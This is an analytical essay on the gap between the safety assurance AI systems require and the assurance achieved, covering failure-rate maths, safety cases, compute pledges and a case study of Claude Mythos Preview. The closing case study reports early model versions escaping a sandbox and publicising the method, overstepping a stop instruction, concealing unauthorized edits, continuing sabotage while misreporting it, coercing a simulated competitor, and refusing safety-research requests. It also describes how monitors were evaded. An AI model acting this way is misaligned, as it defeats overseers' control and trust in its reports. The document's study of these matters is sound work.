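# The gap between the assurance AI systems require and the assurance achieved

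## Three meanings of the alignment–capabilities gap

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment is the degree to which a system reliably tries to do what its developers and users legitimately intend. Capabilities are what a system is able to do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. A language model that could write a working computer virus has that capability even if it refuses every request for one; the refusals are part of its alignment. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic work on both, and people often ask whether alignment is keeping pace with capabilities. Those who think it is falling behind say there is a gap between the two.

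The size of the gap, and even its direction, can depend on a third idea, assurance. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will not cause a stated harm. Safety engineers use the word in much the same way. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) uses it to mean justified confidence that a system has properties such as safety and reliability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, asks for grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risks. How much confidence is sufficient depends on the stakes, so software that shuts down a nuclear reactor requires more than a spam filter does. Required assurance is the confidence in safety that a system's stakes demand before anyone builds it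 or uses it in a given way. Achieved assurance is the confidence that current evidence supports. The assurance gap is the required level minus the achieved level.

### Effort, progress and assurance

Someone who says that alignment is falling behind may be talking about effort, meaning how much money, research staff and computing time go into safety compared with making models more capable. These inputs are fairly easy to count, at least for people inside the companies, but nobody knows the right ratio. A tenth of the budget could be plenty if alignment is easy, and nine tenths could be too little if it is very hard.

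The gap can also mean a difference in how fast alignment and capabilities improve. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that recent capability progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. Such comparisons lack a common unit. Without a way to convert between task length and rate of disobedience, for example, we can't say precisely whether a model that finishes tasks twice as long as before has improved more than one that disobeys half as often.

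Arguments about the gap often combine effort and progress. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, no longer thought it was enough to invest in risk prevention. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". This argument concerns both inputs (investment in risk prevention) and rates (how fast prevention advances relative to capabilities).

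The assurance reading compares the assurance achieved with the assurance required, rather than treating the gap as a race between two quantities. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman came close to this reading on 30 November 2026, when they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes them as saying that the limits "can evolve as confidence in safety, security, and alignment techniques increases". The next step would therefore depend on confidence, not on spending or speed. Altman and Brockman add that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, so in their view good alignment alone would not be enough.

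The three readings can give different verdicts on the same company in the same year. Suppose a developer triples its spending on safety research but only doubles its spending on capabilities. Alignment is then catching up in effort. Suppose the developer can also show that its model misbehaves at most a tenth as often as last year's evidence allowed, while the model's capabilities have grown modestly on any measure. Alignment has then also progressed faster than capabilities. But over the same year, the model's use has grown from a million sessions to a billion, and hospitals have started to let it adjust drug doses. The assurance gap has widened, because a tenfold improvement does not offset a thousand times as many chances to fail, each with more at stake. The developer could narrow the gap without any research by withdrawing the model from hospitals.

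For the same reason, a better-aligned model can carry more risk than its predecessor, as Anthropic judged of its Claude Mythos Preview. How well current models are aligned is also a weak guide to whether the next system will meet the standard it requires. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and posts as evhub (2025), thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent because future systems will be able to do more, so people will need to know more about them before relying on them.

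### A frontier that must stay inside a range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the best-known picture of the problem as a relation between two levels. He puts AI systems on a single scale of power, which covers both what the systems can do and what their operators allow them to do. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Carlsmith calls keeping the frontier inside the range "the main game".

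Three abilities determine how well a developer can keep its capability frontier within the range it can handle safely. Safety progress raises the top of that range, for instance through better control over an AI's motivations or tighter limits on what a rogue AI could do. Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the top of the safe range, and forecasts where both will be with the next model. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range, whether through a company's own caution, agreement among companies or law. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of toxic slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime safely with a heat lamp, look for it with a weak flashlight, or stand still until the way is clear.

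Time matters in this model because extending the safety range is slow. Each generation of systems leaves a limited period in which to make sure that the next will be safe, and Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, observes that this holds even if AI systems do most of the alignment research themselves. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes the essay in a personal capacity.) Rates of progress matter only through their effect on the levels of the safety range and the frontier. A safety range that grows twice as fast as the frontier is still inadequate until it reaches the frontier.

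Carlsmith deliberately leaves open how safe a deployment must be to count as safe. He grants in a footnote that safety is a matter of degree, but says "the model works regardless of the safety standard you fix", for example a given probability of failure. He is right, but the safety range has no position until someone chooses the standard. With the same models and techniques, a developer's frontier may lie well inside its safety range under a standard of one disaster in a hundred years, and well outside it under a standard of one in a million years. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact about the company and still disagree about whether it has gone too far.

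A more basic objection to the model came from a reader of Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, who asked why the two lines should be treated as separate. They are not independent, because more capable AI can do safety research, which raises the safety range, and the essay recommends this process. The reader also pointed out that the same situation could be described by the height of one line and its distance from the other, and saw no reason to prefer Carlsmith's two variables. The phrase "could deploy safely" is also ambiguous. It could mean what is possible for a company that does everything right by the best current understanding, or for a real company with ordinary muddle and miscommunication, and these differ greatly.

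Carlsmith conceded that the lines are not independent, but replied that it still seems natural to think of risk as rising with frontier capabilities, and of the ability to make AI safe as having to keep up. He had left out complications for simplicity, including the gap between what a developer can do and what it will do. He regarded the choice of framework as partly a matter of taste.

That reply seems good enough for the purpose. A household's income and spending also affect each other, and it is still useful to know whether one exceeds the other. The objection does apply to forecasting. Anyone who projects the two lines separately, as if a leap in capabilities would leave the safety range unchanged, will probably misjudge the distance between them, in either direction. The ambiguity in "could" is a more serious problem, because the more favorable meaning puts the safety range higher than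 any actual company's conduct would justify.

### Putting a number on the gap

Carlsmith defines his distance in terms of capability, which has no agreed scale. The assurance gap is easier to quantify because the assurance required and the assurance achieved can both be expressed as failure rates.

Let B be the number of serious failures a year that society will tolerate from a system, and let N be the number of opportunities the system has to fail in a year. N is the system's exposure, and one might count it in requests, actions, hours or miles. To stay within B, the system must fail no more often than

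required failure rate = B / N.

B depends on how bad each failure is. If people will accept one expected death a year from a service, and each serious failure would kill a hundred, then B is 0.01 failures a year, or one a century. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators set lower acceptable probabilities for more extreme harms, as aviation authorities do. For the worst outcomes it lists, such as the total disempowerment of humanity, simple division is probably too lenient, because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the mistake.

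On the other side stands the achieved level. This is the upper bound that the evidence places on the true failure rate; call it U. A run of tests without a failure can supply such a bound, and a longer run supplies a lower one. The gap is then the ratio of the two rates, in powers of ten:

gap = log₁₀ (U ÷ (B/N)) = log₁₀ (U × N ÷ B).

If a chatbot has 100 million sessions a year and the tolerance is 0.01 serious failures a year, its required failure rate is 0.01 divided by 100 million, or 1 in 10 billion. If the evidence shows only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the gap is seven powers of ten. If the chatbot then becomes ten times as popular, the required rate falls to 1 in 100 billion and the gap grows to eight powers of ten, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

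| Case | Tolerated failures a year (B) | Sessions a year (N) | Required rate | Bound from evidence (U) | Gap (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Ten times the use | 0.01 | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Much better evidence | 0.01 | 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 4 |
| Use by a small group | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
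| Milder failures | 1 | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |

Because the gap is a logarithm, the contributions add. A thousandfold improvement in the evidence narrows the gap as much as a thousandfold cut in use, and a developer in a hurry may find the cut in use far easier.

Civil aviation offers a check on whether such tiny rates make sense. The most frequently quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, this amounts to a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure. (The figures imply about 100 million flying hours, or some nine hours a day for each aircraft.) Littlewood and Strigini find the requirement reasonable because the system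 in question is one of many on board that could bring the aircraft down.

The right unit depends on how the system operates. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate of failures over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on each demand for an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. An AI agent that works alone for days might need a rate per action or per hour, since one "session" could include thousands of decisions. The gap is the same in any unit, as long as B/N and U both use it.

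A larger worry is that the formula treats all opportunities alike. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software is always reliable or unreliable in a particular environment, and that test results predict later behaviour only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. A bound obtained by testing with office workers' questions does not hold for use in a hospital, or by people trying to make the model misbehave. When a product spreads into new settings, N goes up and the old U may no longer hold. Using the old U in the formula will then understate the gap where it is growing fastest.

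### Being safe and being known to be safe

The bound U depends on the evidence about a system, so a safe system can still have a large gap. The chatbot in the example might never fail in a billion years, but its gap would still be seven powers of ten because nobody has shown that it is safe. A developer can achieve safety by luck, but assurance requires evidence that entitles people to believe the system will behave safely. A developer with misleading tests may have neither safety nor assurance while believing it has both.

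People in the field increasingly treat making a system safe and proving that it is safe as separate tasks. The research organisation FAR.AI concluded in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that the neglected work is "making these systems safe and being able to prove it". A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog said that an adequate understanding of alignment was unlikely to arrive in time, and that it was "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded". Three decades earlier, Littlewood and Strigini had found the same pattern in conventional software, where the strictest requirements often exceed what engineers can build and even more often exceed what they can demonstrate.

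Missing evidence matters even though only failures cause harm, because whoever decides on a release must do so before knowing whether the system will fail, with only the evidence to go on. For that decision, doubt about a system can also have much the same effect as known danger. Strigini (2023) remarked in a workshop talk that people accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet are uneasy about uncertainty over that probability, although the distinction is often an illusion. Suppose a reviewer is 99 per cent sure that a chatbot never fails, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a hidden flaw that would make it fail in one session out of ten. The chance that it fails in the next session is then 1 in 1,000, the same as for a chatbot known to fail at that rate.

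Over 100 million sessions, the chatbot with the known failure rate will produce about 100,000 failures. The one with the uncertain rate will produce either none or 10 million, and a cautious operator would find out which within the first few dozen sessions. This is a reason to widen access in stages, a practice Strigini describes for vehicle fleets, where a gradual roll-out limits the overall risk while experience builds up. A gradual roll-out works much less well when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

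A bound on a failure rate means little without a stated level of confidence. For the doubtful chatbot, the bound is zero at 99 per cent confidence but 1 in 10 at 99.5 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, therefore pair claims with confidence levels, and say that if they rewrote their 1993 paper, the main change would be to give confidence a larger role. For AI systems with very high stakes, most of the difficulty is probably in establishing enough confidence, because the last 1 per cent of doubt can contribute more to the expected harm than everything measured in testing.

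The usual way to set out such confidence is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the classic definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must show convincingly that the system is safe for a particular use and setting. A safety case breaks a top claim into smaller claims and ties each of those to tests, analyses or operating records. Six industries in the UK use the method. For advanced AI, Clymer and colleagues use the top claim that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. This threshold fixes B for the whole deployment, and the developer then has to show that the combined risk from all of the system's opportunities to fail stays within it.

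"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures such as monitoring would stop it if it tried, or that it is trustworthy and would not try. The developer can also defer to the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. The paper predicts that developers will move from the first argument towards the later ones as models grow more powerful, because models will eventually be able to cause a catastrophe. Only the argument from trustworthiness, and the deference that builds on it, depends on alignment in the strict sense, so a weak or closely guarded model could have ample assurance despite poor alignment.

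Safety cases have known weaknesses. A case may leave out a danger without the reviewer noticing, so Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write an opposing "risk case" each time. Traditional practice also relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and familiar ways of failing, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), whereas an AI model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request and its risks change whenever someone retrains it or connects it to new tools.

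Attainable assurance is the most confidence that present methods could give, even with unlimited effort. It is at least as high as the assurance a developer has achieved, but may be far below what the stakes require. Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments on something close to it, which they call "maximum strength", and also on how practical each argument is and how well it would extend to very powerful systems. No argument gets the top rating on all three.

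The assurance that can be attained depends on the system, on the evidence one can collect about it, and on what people already know about systems of that type. Littlewood and Strigini therefore object to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but as the amount of testing stopped being the obstacle, other doubts became the limit, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure that marks each result as right or wrong are trustworthy. Requirements can also rise faster than attainable assurance. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million. Some twenty years later, the proposed UK EPR, a newer reactor design, required 1 in a billion, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in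 the ability to check such a figure.

A developer whose achieved assurance is below the attainable level can close part of the gap with more staff, tests and time. But if the attainable level is below what the system requires, more of the same work will not close the gap. Unless someone invents better methods, the developer has to choose between holding the system back, deploying it with limited confidence, and openly accepting a lower standard.

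### Who sets the required level

Accepting a lower standard is a legitimate option, but engineers cannot settle it alone, because B is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable and in return for what. Littlewood and Strigini say it is better to make such a decision in "socio-political terms of acceptable risk" than to stretch the technical evidence beyond what it can prove. In the worked example, the gap shrinks from seven powers of ten to five for a person who would accept one serious failure a year instead of one a century, and no experiment could show that person to be wrong.

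Caution can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating where a surgeon could not. Requiring the robot to fail as rarely as an airliner would have led to avoidable deaths. Amodei makes a similar point about AI in general, which he believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Carlsmith also counts delayed benefits among the drawbacks of restraint, though he thinks a wiser civilisation would accept quite a lot of restraint anyway.

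The worked example held B fixed while use grew tenfold. But ten times the use may bring ten times the benefit, and societies often tolerate more total harm from things that many people find useful, such as road traffic. If B rises in proportion to N, the required rate stays the same and wider use creates no gap. That seems a fair way to think about failures that harm only the people who chose to use the product. It is much harder to defend for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, because the victims would include people who never used the system and a single failure might leave no survivors.

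## Effort spent on safety, from OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of effort on AI safety. It announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution, gave itself four years to find one, and promised that over those years the work would get 20 per cent of the compute (computing power) it had already secured. Researchers need compute to train models and run experiments, so a team that is short of it can test few of its ideas.

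Less than a year later, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then moved the remaining members, about 25, to other work. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures among OpenAI's safety researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman.

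Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. The sources agreed that there was a shortage but disagreed about when it began. How far OpenAI missed its target is less clear, because one source said the company never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. That is at most a tenth of what the team could expect if OpenAI meant 20 per cent every year, but the team was on schedule when it closed if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

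The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown quickly since. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year at the time of the pledge and the total then tripled annually. Over four years it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. If Superalignment received 20 units a year, it would get 80 units, or 2 per cent of the total. If the pledge meant 5 units a year, it would get 20 units, or 0.5 per cent. OpenAI could therefore have kept its pledge while giving Superalignment a small and shrinking share of its compute.

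Altman and Brockman answered Leike's criticism by saying that safety work must "match the stakes of each new model". They also said they would emphasise testing models under development over theories about how to make future ones safe. Matching the stakes is a better goal than a percentage, because it ties the work to what each model could do. But it is also much harder to check, because it sets no figure. With the earlier pledge, journalists could find out that a team promised 20 per cent had received far less.

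### Head counts and budget shares

A few months before the pledge, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers on AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more researchers in machine learning as a whole. At OpenAI, a company of about 400 people, he counted about seven working on scalable alignment, meaning methods that would still work on systems too capable for humans to supervise.

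Both numbers in the 300-to-100,000 comparison are rough. Aschenbrenner based the larger one partly on the 30,000 people who attended one machine learning conference in 2021, and many of those researchers probably had little to do with the most advanced systems. He also thought most of the 300 were doing work unlikely to help with superhuman AI. The OpenAI figures, about one person in 57, are probably a better guide to the balance where it mattered most.

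In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The figure is a judgement about priorities, and nobody has derived it from an estimate of how much research the problem needs.

The newest figure from a leading developer is much lower. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company uses its compute. On compute, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of what Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Anthropic expects such figures to change if developers coordinate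 on slowing down, as Amodei has urged.

Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company over the 6 per cent figure, calling it a share of the "available budget" and "not exactly screaming caution". But the estimate covers a single week, and because it leaves out salaries, it would barely count research that depends mainly on people thinking and reading. Mcmurchie also considers today's security and alignment to be orders of magnitude more sophisticated than at the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If that is right, both have progressed a lot while receiving a low share of compute.

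Spending on safety can also grow a great deal while its share of the total stays the same. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to You, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of about $40 billion a year. One per cent of that rate is $400 million a year, which would have paid for almost all of the company's compute and infrastructure in 2023. This is reassuring if safety research needs a fixed amount of computing, but less so if the amount needed grows with the models.

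### Deciding what counts as safety

To compare the shares of compute that two developers devote to safety, people must first agree on what to count. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it and which code and data it used. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check them.

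Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. It spends 64 per cent of its compute on research that improves capabilities, 4 per cent on research that doesn't, and 4 per cent on classifiers that watch for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or stands idle. If all the research that doesn't improve capabilities is safety research, the company could truthfully report three different safety shares. Safety research is 4 per cent of all its compute and about 6 per cent of its research compute (4 out of 68). Counting the classifiers as safety work doubles the share of all compute to 8 per cent, so a company that wanted to look careful could do so by changing its definition.

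Safety work and capabilities work can overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. This improves the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what users intend, and also makes it a more useful product. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards counting work as capabilities research, because they consider it much worse to miss such research than to include other work by mistake.

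Their rule suits their purpose of limiting capabilities research. A company reporting its own safety effort has the opposite incentive, and could count the same feedback training as safety work. Dean and Larsen point out that a company can misclassify work in this way without explicit deception. So a fall from 20 per cent to 6 per cent might mean that a company has cut its safety work, or only that it has adopted a stricter definition.

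Audits would help, though perhaps less with safety shares than with capabilities shares. Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, it matters little for a category that takes up two thirds of the compute. But for a safety programme of Anthropic's reported size, an error that large could make it impossible to tell whether the company had doubled its effort or abandoned it.

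### How the larger spender can have the larger gap

The share of a budget spent on safety, even when perfectly audited, does not measure how hard the problem is or how much safety the money has bought. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have equal research budgets. Alder spends 30 per cent of its budget on safety and makes AI agents that help run electricity grids, where a serious failure could cut off power to a city. Birch spends 3 per cent and makes software that sorts office email, where the worst likely failure is a lost message. Each product performs 10 million tasks a year.

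| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research budget spent on safety | 30% | 3% |
| Tolerated serious failures a year | 0.1 | 100 |
| Required failure rate | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bound from evidence | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Gap (powers of ten) | 4 | −1 |

Birch's evidence is ten times stronger than its product requires. Alder spends ten times as much as Birch, but its evidence is ten thousand times too weak. Birch needs less assurance because its customers can tolerate many more failures. It can also gather evidence more easily, because an email sorter can be tested on a million old messages, while Alder can't black out cities to see how its agents respond.

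Alder could not close its gap by spending a larger share either. If it put its whole research budget into safety, its safety spending would rise only by a factor of 3.3. Even if the bound on its failure rate fell in proportion, the gap would shrink only from 4 powers of ten to about 3.5. To close the rest, Alder would need a much better method, a much larger budget or a less dangerous use for its agents.

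The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gets a similar result from a mathematical model in which a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. One policy moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly in the early years. It reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent if development at full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance, and to 14 per cent if it would carry a 25 per cent chance. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research pays off, so they are illustrations and not forecasts. But they show how little one can infer from effort alone. The policy removes more risk in the more dangerous world (24 percentage points, against 11 in the safer one), yet that world is still left with over three times the risk.

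In Gan's model, a developer that takes the extra compute from capability research also delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. Taking it from customers does not change when capabilities arrive. Two companies could therefore report the same increase in safety compute when only one of them had gained time.

### The case for measuring effort anyway

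A developer controls its effort more directly than any other part of the gap, except restrictions on how people use its models. It can give a team more chips next week, but it can't promise that the team will make a discovery. In 2023, OpenAI could have guaranteed the compute it pledged, though not that it would know how to control a superintelligence by 2027, so people could fairly blame it for falling short on compute.

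Effort is also relatively easy for outsiders to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor its figures. The problem of definitions remains, but it is less serious when evaluators apply the same definition to one company over time. If a developer's safety share halves while its models take on more dangerous work, that is a warning sign, whatever the right share is.

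A company doesn't need to know how hard the problem is before making a useful commitment. Gan compared simple rules that fix the safety share in advance, and found that committing before anyone knows how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, except when safety work also speeds up capabilities. This exception may be important in practice, since feedback training improves both safety and capabilities, and it is a reason for pledges to specify which research they cover.

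Effort figures also help people interpret a lack of progress. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment in 2023 partly because so few people had worked on it. He argued that the effort up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was unsolvable. Slow progress after years of work by thousands of well-equipped researchers would be much worse news.

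Too little effort can limit progress, even though more effort doesn't guarantee it. The Superalignment team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team could tell it was short of chips long before anyone could know whether its research would work.

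## Claude Mythos Preview, a better-aligned model with higher risk

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good test of the progress reading of the gap because both its alignment and its capabilities improved sharply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and test results, calls it the best-aligned model the company has released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rates the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models".

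Mythos Preview behaved much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In adversarial tests, people trying to misuse it succeeded less than half as often, and behaviour related to deception fell by more than half. In one simulation, the model had to finish a difficult task under time pressure with nobody to ask for guidance. It took destructive actions in 0.3 per cent of runs, a lower rate than any earlier Claude model Anthropic tested.

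The model could also find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Largely because of these abilities, Anthropic kept it from general release and offered it to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's own staff used it widely, often giving it more access and less supervision than earlier models.

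### Attempts and successes

Anthropic's risk rating covers whether the model, acting on its own and against Anthropic's intentions, might make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could do so by sabotaging safety research, planting security holes in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself to an outside computer. The rating excludes deliberate misuse by people and unintentional errors by the model.

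To cause harm in any of these ways, the model must attempt the act and the attempt must succeed. For each opportunity, therefore,

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Anthropic judges the chance of an attempt from evidence about alignment, and the chance of success from evidence about its monitoring and security. It states its conclusions in words such as "weak" and "moderate", so nobody can multiply the two chances.

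The evidence on attempts came from earlier models, checks on training, audits with simulated users and monitoring of staff use. It showed one worrying pattern, which Anthropic calls recklessness. The model sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get past an obstacle to a task. Researchers asked an early version to escape from a sealed-off test computer and send a message to the person running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another early version was asked to stop one evaluation job but stopped every user's similar jobs, despite a specific warning to be careful.

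Very rarely, the model also hid what it had done. One early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the change history. Anthropic's automated monitoring found dishonesty about improper actions, or attempts to hide them, in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (single responses by the model). All the clear cases Anthropic found involved versions earlier than the final one.

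This figure counts only what the monitor noticed, so the true rate could be higher. A staff member on loan from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. According to Anthropic, the monitor caught roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy a human devised. The count would therefore include clumsy concealment but might miss skilled concealment.

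Anthropic argues that if Mythos Preview had a consistent hidden goal, it would probably have given itself away, because it is poor at keeping secrets. In one set of tests, a model must carry out a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of the cases in which it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never succeeded.

The model might also behave badly only in rare situations that never came up in testing. To see whether its methods would catch such a model, Anthropic trained one to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed the problem, although Anthropic's monitoring caught the harmful behaviour and audits had succeeded in earlier exercises of this kind. Overall, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the harmful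 acts, less than it had in previous models.

The chance that an attempt would succeed depends heavily on monitoring. Anthropic thinks the model may be able to do everything the harmful acts require if nobody is watching and it can retry after failures. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore reads much of Mythos Preview's work for staff and flags suspicious behaviour, and researchers review about 50 flagged records a week. The monitor caught all five attacks in an internal exercise and withstood about three quarters of the strategies that METR's tester tried with moderate effort. Anthropic admits that these defences rely significantly on the model not knowing their weaknesses.

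A monitor can miss some attempts and still be useful if the model makes several, because one detection would start a search for the others. Anthropic expects that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, and supports this with a short calculation. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

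n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance of attacking exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37 per cent for large n. So even a model that chose the best p would have about a 63 per cent chance of never attacking or attacking at least twice.

The calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because the chance that the model never attacks makes up 37 of those 63 percentage points. If the model attacks at all, the chance that it attacks only once is about 58 per cent, and higher if p is lower. A cautious attacker would therefore usually give the monitor just one chance. Anthropic's better argument, which its tests support, is that Mythos Preview is bad at acting at a chosen low rate.

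Anthropic also listed its reasons for thinking that each of six routes to serious harm was unlikely. It rated every reason moderate or weak.

### A developer that grades its own model

Anthropic had an obvious interest in a good result, and it designed, ran and interpreted most of the tests. Mythos Preview also helped to grade itself. In the main audit, one AI model put Mythos Preview through about 2,300 sessions designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model scored what it did. Mythos Preview filled both roles in half of the sessions, because Anthropic found it much better than older models at bringing out worrying behaviour, and Opus 4.6 filled them in the other half. The two halves gave the same overall trends, and no measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an older model under one judge and significantly better under the other. This is decent evidence against simple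 self-favouritism, though both judges came from Anthropic and could share blind spots.

Outside evidence was more mixed. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI placed an early version of Mythos Preview at or near the top of the rankings on Petri, an open-source version of the audit. But Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, found an early version substantially more aggressive than its predecessors. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. The instructions had encouraged ruthlessness by telling the models to maximise profits and warning that all but the most profitable would be shut down.

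Another outside partner gave models a research task in which someone had already taken small steps to sabotage the work. Two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12 and 7 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, what it told the user conflicted with its private reasoning 65 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The partner saw no sabotage when nothing in the task suggested it, but the models could often tell such tests from real use, which weakens that result. The final model also did worse on one of Anthropic's own tests, refusing at least in part 18 per cent of requests for help with AI safety research, up from 12 per cent.

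These results make "essentially every dimension" look too generous, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that risk had risen. A company that wants a good result has more reason to understate risk than to exaggerate it, so the comparison with earlier models is easier to believe than the claim that the risk is very low. (Anthropic may gain something from a reputation for building powerful models, but probably not from a reputation for building reckless ones.)

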